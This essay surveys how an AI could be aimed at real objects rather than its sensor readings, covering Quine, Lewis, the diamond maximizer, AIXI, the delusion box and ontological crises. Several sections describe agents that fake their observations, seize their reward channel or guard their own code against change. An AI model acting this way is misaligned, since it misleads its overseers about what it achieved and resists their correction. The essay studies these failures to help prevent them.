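# Aiming an AI at Things in the World: How a System Could Pick Out External Objects and Pursue Them

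## What it means to aim a system at something in the world

Aiming an AI system at something in the world means building it so that its actions serve a thing outside the system, such as a cup, a diamond or a person's health, and not merely its own sensor readings or its own estimate of that thing. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and it draws on older philosophy about how a word or thought comes to be about one thing and not another. It matters because people want AI to improve their lives, and a capable system that pursues only the record of an improvement may find it easier to alter the record than to make the improvement. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, see ample evidence that people and AI systems largely arrive at the same concepts, though this is not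 guaranteed. Others hold that no known training method aims a system at external things.

### One robot, three goals

Suppose that someone tells a household robot to keep a cup on the kitchen table. An *observation* is anything that reaches the robot through a sensor or other input, such as the grids of pixels from its camera. The robot's *world-model* is the part of the system that predicts observations by representing what produces them. When a cereal box hides the cup, no pixel shows it, but a good world-model still holds a value for the cup's position, because that value helps predict what the camera will show once someone moves the box. A quantity that the system infers rather than observes is a *latent variable*. A world-model's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the robot's surroundings. This robot's ontology might contain cups, tables and distances,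 or only coloured surfaces, or something that English has no name for. If the latent variable stands for anything, its *referent* is the china object on the table. A robot's "belief" is just the value its world-model gives to such a variable.

A designer can turn the instruction into a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the robot tries to make as high as it can in expectation. But there are at least three rules to choose from. An image goal gives a point for every minute in which the camera image shows the cup on the table. A belief goal gives the point when the robot's world-model has the cup on the table, and a cup goal gives it when the cup is on the table. On an ordinary day the three rules award the same points. They part in situations like these:

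| Situation | Image shows the cup on the table | Robot believes it is there | It is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup lies on the floor, and the robot hangs a photograph of the laid table before its own lens | yes | no | no |
| The lights go out | no | yes | yes |
| A visitor takes the cup away while the cereal box hides it | no | yes | no |

The robot can bring about some of these situations itself, so the choice of rule affects what it does. Suppose the cup has fallen to the floor. The robot could try to pick it up, which succeeds nine times in ten. It could also hang up the photograph or overwrite the part of its memory that stores the cup's position, both of which always succeed. The image goal favours hanging up the photograph, the belief goal favours overwriting the memory, and only the cup goal favours picking up the cup.

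The cup goal differs from the belief goal even though the robot can only ever act on its beliefs. A robot with the cup goal uses its present world-model to predict what each action will lead to, but it scores the predicted cup, not the predicted memory. When it considers overwriting its memory, its world-model correctly predicts that the cup will still be on the floor afterwards, so the action gets no points. The cup goal doesn't protect against honest error, as the visitor example shows, but it does give the robot a reason to look behind the box, whereas the belief goal can give it a reason not to look.

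Training makes the choice harder to control. A designer who trains the robot with a score has to compute it from something measurable, most likely the images. As long as nobody leaves photographs around, a high image score and a cup on the table occur together, and robots with any of the three goals get the same score. The image is then a *proxy*, something that accompanied the intended target in training or measurement but may not accompany it elsewhere.

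### Three questions about any target

Whether the designer has aimed the robot at the cup depends on three questions, which also apply when the target is a diamond, a flower or a person's welfare.

1. Is there a definite thing to aim at?
2. Where is it in the system's world-model?
3. Is it what the system's behaviour pursues?

A designer who wants a robot to pursue a particular cup has to settle whether it is still the same cup after it has been broken and glued together, and whether an identical one would do. The designer then has to find the part of the robot's world-model that stands for the cup. This is a case of the pointers problem, which Alignment Forum's *The Pointers Problem* describes as working out what in the world, or in another world-model, corresponds to a given world-model's latent variables. And just as a person can know where the dentist is and never go, a robot may track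 the cup perfectly while its behaviour is aimed at the image of the cup rather than the cup itself.

### Why good prediction does not locate the cup

It would be convenient if training a world-model to predict well also put the cup in a known place inside it. It does not, and a little probability shows why. Write x for the images and z for the latent variables. The world-model's prediction is

P(x) = Σ P(z) · P(x given z),

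a sum over all the values that z can take. Now recode the latent variables by any one-to-one rule, so that w = f(z). Give each w the probability that its z had, and let it produce the same images. Every term of the sum survives under a new name, so P(x) stays the same for every possible image. More footage would not tell the two world-models apart.

For the robot, let z be two positions along the kitchen wall, in whole centimetres from the corner: the cup at 120 and the middle of the table at 100. The tabletop runs from 60 to 140. A second world-model stores the sum of the positions, 220, and their difference, 20. It predicts exactly as well, and anyone who knows how it encodes the positions can recover the cup's by adding the two numbers and halving the result, but no single variable in it is the cup's position. Suppose a designer assumes that the first variable is the cup's position and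 writes the goal "keep the first variable between 60 and 140". A robot with the first model will keep the cup on the table, as intended. If the table stays where it is, a robot with the second model can meet the goal only by taking the cup off the table and carrying it to within 40 centimetres of the corner.

This example is mild because a short formula translates one world-model into the other. The general difficulty, which Wentworth and Lorell trace to the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, is that models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have radically different internal structures.

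### Quine's rabbit

Quine came to the difficulty through language. His best-known example, which he revisits in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), concerns a linguist among people whose language no outsider can interpret. A speaker says "Gavagai" where the linguist, in the speaker's position, might have said "Rabbit". The linguist tries the word out on later occasions and watches for assent or dissent. If all goes well, he can firmly translate the one-word sentence as "Lo, a rabbit", but he still does not know what "gavagai" refers to as a term. The candidates in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), as Williams (2008) sets them out in *Gavagai again*, include rabbits, temporal slices of rabbits, and undetached rabbit parts. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, so the linguist cannot point at one without also pointing at the other two.

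The linguist could settle what "gavagai" refers to by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one only if he already knew the local word for "same". The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman* shows how translating that word differently makes up for translating "gavagai" differently. The linguist's question can be translated as "Is this the same rabbit as that?" or as "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?", and the speaker's answer fits both.

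*Pursuit of Truth* takes the point further by reinterpreting "Tabitha", the name of a cat, to refer to the entire cosmos except the cat. If we reinterpret every other term for a body the same way and adjust the predicates to match, each sentence stays true or false as before. Observation constrains whole sentences, but the object each term refers to "goes neutral and is up for grabs", as Quine puts it.

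None of this would change what the robot does so long as the entire scheme changed together. The same cup would end up on the same table. Problems arise when someone takes one term out of the scheme and builds a goal on it, as the designer did with the sum of the two positions. Quine thought that the indeterminacy of translation would rarely obtrude in practice, because a linguist assumes that the speaker thinks much as he does. But this means the translator "is bound to impose about as much as he discovers". An engineer who finds a variable that rises whenever the cup is on the table, and labels it "cup on table", runs the same risk. The engineer has one advantage, which is that a better test can catch many of the mistakes that matter. Walking round the table is enough to tell a cup from a photograph of one, whereas no observation can tell a rabbit from its undetached parts.

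Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, made the argument about whole theories. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory of physics, and neither word is essential to any report of an observation, the new theory makes the same predictions as the old one. But the two theories contradict each other, because some claims about electrons are true according to one and false according to the other. Quine granted that an ordinary person would call them one theory in two wordings. He therefore asked the stronger question of whether our system of the world must have rivals that agree with it on every observation but that no reinterpretation of terms could turn into it. He left the question open.

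In *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, Johannesson (2022) proves that the answer is yes for every consistent theory that postulates infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list. The proof assumes that the theory is written in first-order logic and that its vocabulary divides neatly into empirical and theoretical words, which isn't true of a neural network. The existence of a rival theory also doesn't make it likely that training would produce one. Still, the result gives us reason to doubt that perfect prediction alone guarantees a world-model we can translate.

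### Lewis on natural properties

If observation and use leave so much open, it is puzzling that people manage to talk about rabbits at all. David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought that what a word refers to depends partly on the things themselves. In one sense of "property", as Lewis (1983) explains in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, any class of things, however miscellaneous, counts as a property, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Only a small minority are *natural* properties, which make the things that share them alike and affect what those things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Green is more natural than "grue", a property that philosophers invented. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before that date.

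The more natural a candidate is, the more *eligible* it is to be what a word means. Lewis compares a cat, Bruce, with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and chemistry of the matter change abruptly at Bruce's boundary but not much at the chunk's, so Bruce is a far better candidate for what a name refers to.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, uses this idea against an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam had observed that if our words only have to refer to whatever makes our theory true, almost any consistent theory can be made true of almost any world. Lewis adds the requirement that the referents be eligible, and says that the right interpretation best balances the eligibility of the referents with the truth of the theory. He also points out that the referents must actually be natural. Adding "our words refer to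 natural things" to the theory doesn't ensure this, because those words need interpreting too. A designer who adds "and by *cup* I mean the real cup" to a robot's instructions has the same problem.

Lewis makes a parallel argument about beliefs and desires, and it bears directly on whether behaviour can reveal a goal. Describe an agent by the probability it gives to each way the world might be and by the value it sets on each. Then take two possible worlds in which the agent receives the same evidence and behaves in the same way. Lewis shows that one can exchange their probabilities and values, as pairs, and the agent's behaviour will make exactly as much sense as before. Let one world contain the cup on the table and the other a flawless illusion of it:

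| Interpretation of the robot | Probability of cup | Value of cup | Probability of illusion | Value of illusion | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pursues the cup and trusts its camera | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| It pursues an illusion and expects one | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

No behaviour could show which row is correct. Lewis's remedy is to presume that people's beliefs are reasonable and the objects of their desires are natural. For example, we assume that people want to live long, rather than to live long unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

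This resolves the cases of grue and the chunk of matter, but perhaps not that of the rabbit. In a footnote to *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis concedes that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves". Everyday objects are also some way down his scale, because the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and only long chains of definition connect these to cats, pencils and cups. Scholars also disagree about whether Lewis held the view. Schwarz (2013), in *Against Magnetism*, denies that he ever endorsed it. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride have since claimed decisive evidence that he did, but Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, is not convinced.

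A larger gap for anyone building a robot is that Lewis's theory doesn't predict which variables a trained world-model will contain. Lewis was explaining what makes a thought about something, and he expressly denied that he was reporting a fact of psychology, such as that our minds have a built-in interest in natural properties. The natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide range of minds in the same environment converge on approximately the same concepts, does make such a prediction, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

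## The diamond maximizer: writing down a goal about physical objects

A cup is a hard target partly because nobody can say exactly what counts as one. In *Diamond maximizer*, the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) removes this difficulty with a thought experiment. He asks for a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible, given unlimited computing power. If nobody can write such a program even for a goal this simple, then the complexity of human values can't be the only thing that makes alignment hard.

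### Why diamond

Diamond is carbon in which every atom bonds to four others, so Yudkowsky can define the goal in a few lines. He counts a carbon atom when it has covalent bonds (shared electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, measured by a clock travelling with each atom. He leaves the precise meaning of "bonded" to the reader, provided that whatever scores highest is something we would call diamond.

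Even this definition seems to have contained a mistake at first. A reader, Malcolm Ocean, quoted it with "three" other carbon atoms instead of the current "four", and asked whether that was right. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours make graphite, so an agent with the earlier goal might have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

A precise goal means the designer doesn't have to convey complicated values. But an agent that runs on a physical computer still has to understand that its computer is part of the world and can be smashed. It may also have to build successors that share its goal and deal with other agents that can predict its choices. Yudkowsky therefore describes an easier, "unreflective" version, in which the computer is outside the physical world, connected to it only by inputs and outputs, and no other agent predicts its choices. He thinks the main remaining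 difficulty is *ontology identification*, which means finding the things a goal is about inside a world-model whose ontology was not known in advance. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that he doubted making diamond was much easier than the goals people really care about.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that explains AI alignment, describes two ways the designer can fail here. The designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there could be something more basic than protons and quarks. Or the designer may know exactly what diamonds are but not how the agent's world-model represents them.

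### What AIXI predicts

The standard example of an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. Each of AIXI's observations includes a reward between 0 and 1, and AIXI acts to collect as much reward as it can. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, summarise the mathematics, which comes to this procedure:

1. Take every computer program that, given the agent's past actions, outputs exactly the observations that the agent has received. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment.
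2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the power −n, where n is its length in bits, so that shorter programs count for more.
3. For each possible action, work out the probability of each possible next observation. This is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs predicting that observation.
4. Value each action by the reward it can be expected to bring from now until some horizon, on the assumption that the agent will also choose the best action at every later step.
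5. Take the action with the highest value, receive the next observation, and discard every program that got it wrong.

Suppose only two programs are left, one 20 bits long and the other 23. The shorter has eight times the weight of the longer, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling a lever and the longer one predicts 0, the expected reward from one pull is 8/9. If AIXI pulls the lever and no reward comes, it discards the shorter program and keeps the longer one.

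No computer can run AIXI. A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs that are shorter than l bits and run in less than time t, but it still needs far more computation than any real machine can provide.

To make AIXI pursue diamond, a designer would have to replace the reward in step 4 with the amount of diamond that each program predicts. But the programs predict only observations. As Arbital explains, we know what a program's output means because AIXI compares it with the signal from its webcam. We have no similar way to interpret the rest of the program. A program that predicts the webcam signal well may contain a model of the room that is accurate down to the atom, but we don't know the model's format or where to find diamonds in it.

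The program may not model the room directly. In Arbital's example, a program simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, then gets that civilisation to predict the webcam's next bits. To count diamonds with this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and find the concept closest to "diamond". The count would also depend on the civilisation having worked out how much diamond there is outside the simulation. A short formula recovered the cup's position from the kitchen robot's sum and difference, but no formula works for every program that AIXI considers.

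A designer could easily reward AIXI for pictures of diamonds instead, since pictures are observations. But AIXI would then have reason to build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied this kind of shortcut in general. They add a device called a *delusion box* between the environment and the agent's sensors, so that everything the environment sends to the agent passes through it. The agent can program the box as part of any action, but at first the box passes observations on unchanged. They ask whether an agent that has learned about the box would use it to replace its observations.

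An agent that maximizes reward would, because it can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Ring and Orseau work out how sure it has to be. Let P be the probability it gives to there being a box, and let r be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most

P · r + (1 − P) · 1,

where the second term generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If honest work brings half the maximum reward, the agent needs to be just over two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work brings nine-tenths of the maximum, it needs to be about 91 per cent sure.

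Ring and Orseau's next agent is closer to one that collects pictures of diamonds. It gets a single point when its observations meet some condition, and the point's value halves with each step of delay. Suppose the agent could program the box to display a satisfying sequence in three steps, while producing the same sequence without the box would take ten. By their formula, the agent will use the box even if it is far from confident that this will work, as long as it thinks the probability is above 2 to the power −7, or 1/128.

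An agent rewarded for predicting its observations would also use the box, to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, since it learns nothing about the rest of the environment from observations it has written for itself. However, that agent is of little use to someone who wants diamonds. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments rather than rigorous proofs.

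Yudkowsky had made a similar argument before Ring and Orseau. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, he held that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so wouldn't do what its users were trying to train it to do. Such an agent might still do harm once it had its reward. Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's program, and find in a simplified case that the best policy for a reward-maximizing agent is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The reward-maximizing agent has to prevent changes to its code because its reward is secure only while nobody changes it.

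### Utility functions on a learned model

All three agents that use the box have utility functions that depend on their observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, instead proposes an agent that infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then calculates its utility from that model. Like the robot with the cup goal, such an agent gains nothing by deceiving itself, because its model predicts that programming the delusion box to show diamonds would produce more pictures of diamonds but no more actual diamonds. Hibbard also argues that, under some common assumptions, agents that could rewrite their own utility functions would choose not to.

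The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes that the designer write specifications, which the agent then matches to structures in the model it learns. He accepts that these specifications rely on assumptions about the environment, so the approach won't work in every possible one, but he expects it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world. He leaves open what the specification for diamond should contain and how to make sure that it matches diamond in a model nobody has seen yet.

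Hibbard's later summary, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the model has to be accurate. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. An agent can correct such an error by looking more closely. A bad match between specification and model is harder to detect because the model may be perfectly accurate, as the robot's model of the cup's location was when it carried the cup off the table.

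### An agent that can only imagine atoms

A designer could avoid the matching problem by allowing only models in a format chosen beforehand. In Arbital's example, the designer knows about atoms but not nuclei, as a physicist might have in 1900, so every hypothesis is a simulated universe of indivisible atoms. The simulation stores each atom as a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is number 6, so the same short program can count the diamond in every hypothesis by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

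Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic. Classical physics gets some ordinary phenomena wrong, such as how much a hot object glows at short wavelengths, so the designer patches the simulation until it reproduces everything people have observed so far. A simulation of atoms also doesn't specify where the agent is or what its webcam records. Arbital therefore assumes that each simulated universe contains exactly one unlimited computer, and that a fixed rule turns the simulated light falling on its webcam into webcam data. AIXI-atomic then works much as AIXI does, but adds up expected diamond instead of expected reward. In a universe that really was made of indivisible atoms, it might well be a diamond maximizer, and it would gain nothing from a delusion box.

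In our universe, atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so AIXI-atomic will eventually see experimental results that its patched physics can't explain. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, as a scientist would, because it has no hypothesis in which they do. But a universe of indivisible atoms can contain a computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the data is therefore that an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, simulates our physics and controls what the webcam receives.

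On this hypothesis, a diamond ring in front of the webcam is only a pattern in the computer's memory. It contains no 6s bonded to four other 6s, so the agent's utility function assigns it no value. Only diamond in the outside universe, where the computer is, counts, so AIXI-atomic will choose its actions to increase the diamond there. Arbital says that it isn't obvious what this would lead the agent to do, but there is no reason to expect it to fill our universe with diamond.

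Simply adding the right physics to the list of hypotheses wouldn't fix this. Suppose that AIXI-atomic could also consider universes made of quarks, but kept the same utility function, which finds no indivisible carbon in them and returns 0 whatever happens. The expected utility of an action is then

P(quarks) · 0 + P(atoms) · (expected diamond if the world is made of atoms).

Only the second term depends on the action. An agent that was 99.9999 per cent sure it lived in a universe of quarks would still choose every action for its effects in the remaining one-in-a-million case. As Arbital points out, giving quark universes no probability and giving them all the same utility lead to the same behaviour. This is closely related to Lewis's point that we can exchange an agent's probabilities and values without changing what it does. Here we know which beliefs and values the designer intended, but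 the agent behaves as if it cared only about a kind of carbon that doesn't exist.

### What carbon turns out to be

Nearly everyone who values diamonds would still value them after learning that carbon atoms have nuclei. They would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and that a bond is a sharing of electrons. Arbital calls the problem of getting an agent to do the same *utility rebinding*. The agent's utility function refers to things in its old ontology, and it needs one that refers to the appropriate things in the new ontology. Researchers have proposed procedures for translating a utility function between very simple models, but according to Arbital, there is no known formula, or even a candidate, that would produce this common-sense behaviour.

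A designer today could avoid AIXI-atomic's mistake by writing quantum fields into the hypotheses. That would be risky, since physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may still find something more fundamental.

Arbital suggests that people sometimes face a version of this problem themselves. Some despair at the thought that reality is only atoms and empty space, and wonder where that leaves love or other people. One explanation is that our desires evolved to respond to the brain's representation of a person, and picturing a cloud of atoms doesn't trigger them. Most of us come to see that the people are still there, made of atoms. But we can't state the rule we use to identify them, so we can't give it to a machine.

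Rebinding can also reveal ambiguities in the old goal. A carbon-14 atom has eight neutrons instead of the usual six, so it is heavier, but it forms the same bonds. An agent that didn't know about neutrons would have had only one type of carbon in its model, and its utility function wouldn't specify whether carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky counts carbon nuclei with any number of neutrons, but he can write that rule only because he already knows about neutrons.

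Arbital says the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person has the same structure. We are used to caring about whole human minds. Once we learn that minds have parts, we have to decide how much to care about a mind with a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Even if we knew all the facts about chimpanzee brains, we would still have to decide, and any redefinition of "person" in terms of brain regions involves such a decision, whether or not anyone notices. It may be possible to separate the technical part of rebinding from these judgements. For instance, a method might reliably rebind "carbon" to ordinary carbon while flagging carbon-14 as a case to ask about.

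An agent with limited computing power would probably run into the problem long before it discovered new physics, because it couldn't represent everything atom by atom. It would treat an aeroplane as having wings when designing for airflow, as made of atoms when doing chemistry and as made of nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. Arbital calls this a *multi-level map*. If the agent found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, its utility function could no longer identify them, even if its beliefs about physics hadn't changed. According to the article, there was no known proposal at the time for doing probability theory with such maps, even with infinite computing power. A useful start would be a method for just two levels, in which the agent fills in the lower level only where it needs to and learns both levels from evidence.

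### Proposals for finding diamond in a model

Most of Arbital's suggestions start from a *transparent prior*, a set of hypotheses broad enough to explain any computable stream of observations but written in a language we know how to read. A simple example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents the world as a set of variables and specifies how each depends on others from one moment to the next. Because the network represents causes, a goal can refer to "the cause of this picture", which makes no sense for an arbitrary program. The hope is that in a richer language of this kind, with objects and categories, the simplest good explanation of the data would already contain a category for diamond, listed somewhere we could find it. But if the language suits the world badly, the best hypothesis might be a network that simulates some other program, which is how AIXI-atomic went wrong.

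With a readable model, the designer could search for diamond by description. To find carbon, Arbital suggests looking for things made of three kinds of smaller things, six of each, near one another, that share things of the first kind with four similar neighbours. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed. But if the three kinds are electrons, protons and neutrons, this description rules out carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, and so defines carbon differently from Yudkowsky.

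Another idea is to show the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and define diamond as whatever causes the pictures. But the lamp, the lens and the photographer also cause them, so this definition doesn't single out the diamond. Arbital describes a further worry, credited to Christiano, that a sufficiently advanced agent might consider that distant superintelligences could be simulating many copies of it. If it couldn't tell itself apart from the copies, those superintelligences could make almost anything the most probable cause of its observations.

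When a method finds several candidates, Arbital suggests that the agent ask its programmers instead of pursuing a mixture. This requires the agent to know what a programmer is, and a change of ontology can affect that concept too. If an agent was told that programmers are made of carbon atoms, its new model may contain only quantum fields. The programmers could also inspect the model, although they might have to do so again after every major change. Arbital suggests that if they could read the changes fast enough, the problem might never arise in practice for some kinds of system.

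The article proposes testing these ideas on a small scale first. An agent would learn a simple network and pursue a goal about something two causal steps away from its sensors, using a program that searches the learned model for that thing. The experimenters could then give the agent information that changed the model and see whether its goal changed smoothly too. They would also need to check that the agent had no incentive to influence the search, because an agent that gets points for whatever the search labels "diamond" might cause it to label something easier to obtain.

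A reader commenting on the article objected that the whole problem comes from the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which the reader thought was an obvious dead end. A realistic system would learn what a word like "programmer" means from experience, and could use the same ability to work out what the word means after a change in physics. According to this reader, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently given the same response.

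This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic as a picture of how AI will be built, since people now train systems on data and don't write out lists of atom types. It does less to show how to obtain a diamond maximizer. Even if a system has learned a flexible concept of diamond, someone still has to connect its behaviour to that concept, either by finding the concept among the system's latent variables or, as others have proposed, by training the system to value diamonds. The same reader granted that getting agents to care about things in the world does seem to be a real problem.

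### Ruthenis's readable world-model

Thane Ruthenis is trying to get a world-model that is learned from data but in a form people can read. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, describes this programme as a way round the full alignment problem. It aims to build a powerful world-model with no agent attached, which people would study for knowledge that could make AI safe, such as how to interpret neural networks or enhance human intelligence. Understanding the model would be like getting to know a huge piece of software while learning new physics from a textbook. An earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, argued that being able to read an AI's world-model perfectly would be enough for robust alignment, and that this was a more realistic aim than also reading its goals and thoughts.

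Ruthenis's main evidence that a readable model is possible is that people have one. We can hold very little in mind at once, yet we understand biology by breaking bodies into organs, organs into tissues and tissues into cells, and each step is simple given the others. He infers that the world must have a structure that allows this. He grants that we can reach parts of our own world-models only by intuition, but thinks a model as readable as ours would be enough.

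Ruthenis proposes to obtain such a model by compressing data. The shortest complete description of a large body of data would state each regularity once and refer back to it wherever it recurred, so it ought to be organised into levels of abstraction. A neural network may find the same regularities, but we don't know how to read the form in which it stores them. He would therefore measure length in a language that people already read, such as Python. If Python were a poor language for describing the universe, the shortest description would first define a better one and then use it. He expects these definitions to lead from Python to the new language in simple steps that a reader could follow. Writing out a neural network in Python wouldn't give a short description, because each parameter would add to the length.

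This is meant to prevent the failure of AIXI-atomic, whose best hypothesis also used the permitted language to build something that worked in a quite different one. Whether it succeeds depends on the shortest route from Python to a good theory of the universe. Compression may find small, comprehensible steps if that route runs through them, but it will favour an obscure piece of code that happens to work if that is shorter. Ruthenis expects some messiness of this kind and thinks practical adjustments could deal with it. His confidence rests on the claim that the universe has one privileged structure of abstractions, which is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

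He divides the work into three problems:

| Problem | Example | Status in September 2025, according to Ruthenis |
|---|---|---|
| Learning an abstraction from the parts that make it up | Getting from molecules to the cell they form | Theory well developed |
| Recognising a known abstraction in new parts | The front page of a news site is about different things each day | Understood in outline, not yet formalised |
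| Dividing raw data into samples that share a structure | Deciding which stretches of data to compare | Barely started |

The problems depend on each other, because learning an abstraction takes many examples of it, and finding those examples takes some idea of the abstraction. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, the instalment on dividing up the data, is very short because Ruthenis had done little work on that topic. His optimistic estimate for the whole programme was three to five years, and he thought less than a decade was realistic.

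Ruthenis offered small payments to anyone who found a flaw that changed his mind, and readers raised several objections. One argued that a good world-model needs an agent, because there is no end of things to find out and a system can only choose what to study if it wants something. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts, for example, could discover far more about them than anyone has ever known. Ruthenis replied that people can direct the process by choosing its data, and that a model doesn't have to contain every idea in advance, just as people can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored one.

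Another reader, who works on algorithms that infer programs from data, thought the plan would need a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to its central problem. They asked whether research on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms, and what Ruthenis knew that specialists had missed. Ruthenis replied that he was using different tools but preferred to explain his advantage privately, so outsiders have little reason to share his optimism about the timetable.

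Readers also worried that agents inside such a model might suspect they are in a simulation and act on that suspicion. People shape much of the world, so an accurate model has to include people and other agents. Ruthenis would try to leave agents out of the data, for example by modelling only biology or physics, and would have the model summarise agents instead of simulating them in detail. Another worry was that a better method of prediction could help someone build a more dangerous AI. Ruthenis proposed sharing the sensitive parts only with people he trusted, but a reader replied that the founders of the leading AI companies would once have said something similar.

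The reader also objected by citing a theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg, which implies that any computable method able to predict very complex sequences must itself be complex. The reader took this to mean that a world-model can't be both powerful and easy to interpret. Ruthenis's reply is persuasive, though limited. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily because they can find the article they need and ignore the rest. The theorem sets a minimum for how much a good predictor contains, but doesn't address how well it is organised.

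If the programme succeeded, a designer could look up diamond in the model and see what it was made of, but would still have to build an agent that pursued it. Ruthenis leaves that step out because he is deeply sceptical that anyone can tackle it directly.

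## Carrying a goal from one model of the world to another

AIXI-atomic could never give up its belief in indivisible atoms. An agent that can change its mind about what the world is made of has a different problem, because its goal may refer to things that its new world-model doesn't contain. It is then in an *ontological crisis*, meaning that its goal is defined in an ontology it has replaced. A similar problem arises when an AI serves a person, because the person's goals concern things in their own world-model, while the AI predicts events with a different one. In both cases, someone has to translate the goal from one world-model into the other.

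### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms.

The agent's inputs stay the same whatever model it uses, so a goal about inputs, like AIXI's, would avoid the crisis. De Blanc rejects this because, as with the delusion box, the agent may try to manipulate those inputs. He wants programmers to write a utility function for one model they understand and a procedure to translate it into every other model, ideally before they switch the agent on.

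His procedure works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probability of each sensor reading. A model with n states therefore consists of one n-by-n table of probabilities for each action, plus one table for the readings.

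In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end, or just possibly to the fourth square, and that any other answer would be counterintuitive.

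To get an answer from the models themselves, he looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

new utility of s = Σ φ(t given s) · U(t),

where U is the old utility function and the sum runs over the old states t. The names of the states mustn't affect φ, so a model that has merely relabelled its states can't mislead the procedure. If the two models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if they are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so.

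The search for φ also needs a map ψ in the other direction, from old states to new ones. Together, the maps should let each model do the other's work. To predict what moving right will do in the five-square corridor, for instance, the agent can translate its present square into the four-square model, move right there, and translate the result back. The prediction should agree with what the five-square model predicts directly. De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

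D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p · log(p/q),

which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to what P expects. He chooses φ and ψ to make this total as small as possible:

Σ [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The T's are the tables for moving between states, the A's are the tables for sensor readings, and 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. The sum runs over the actions, and each D adds up the divergences for every state. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in the sensor terms, which makes the tables the wrong size. The version here follows his description in words.)

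He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. The best result was this:

| Square in the new corridor | Corresponding square in the old corridor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as intuition suggests. This result depends largely on the sensor, because only one square in each model produces the "right end" reading, and a map that failed to connect those two squares would make the divergence infinite.

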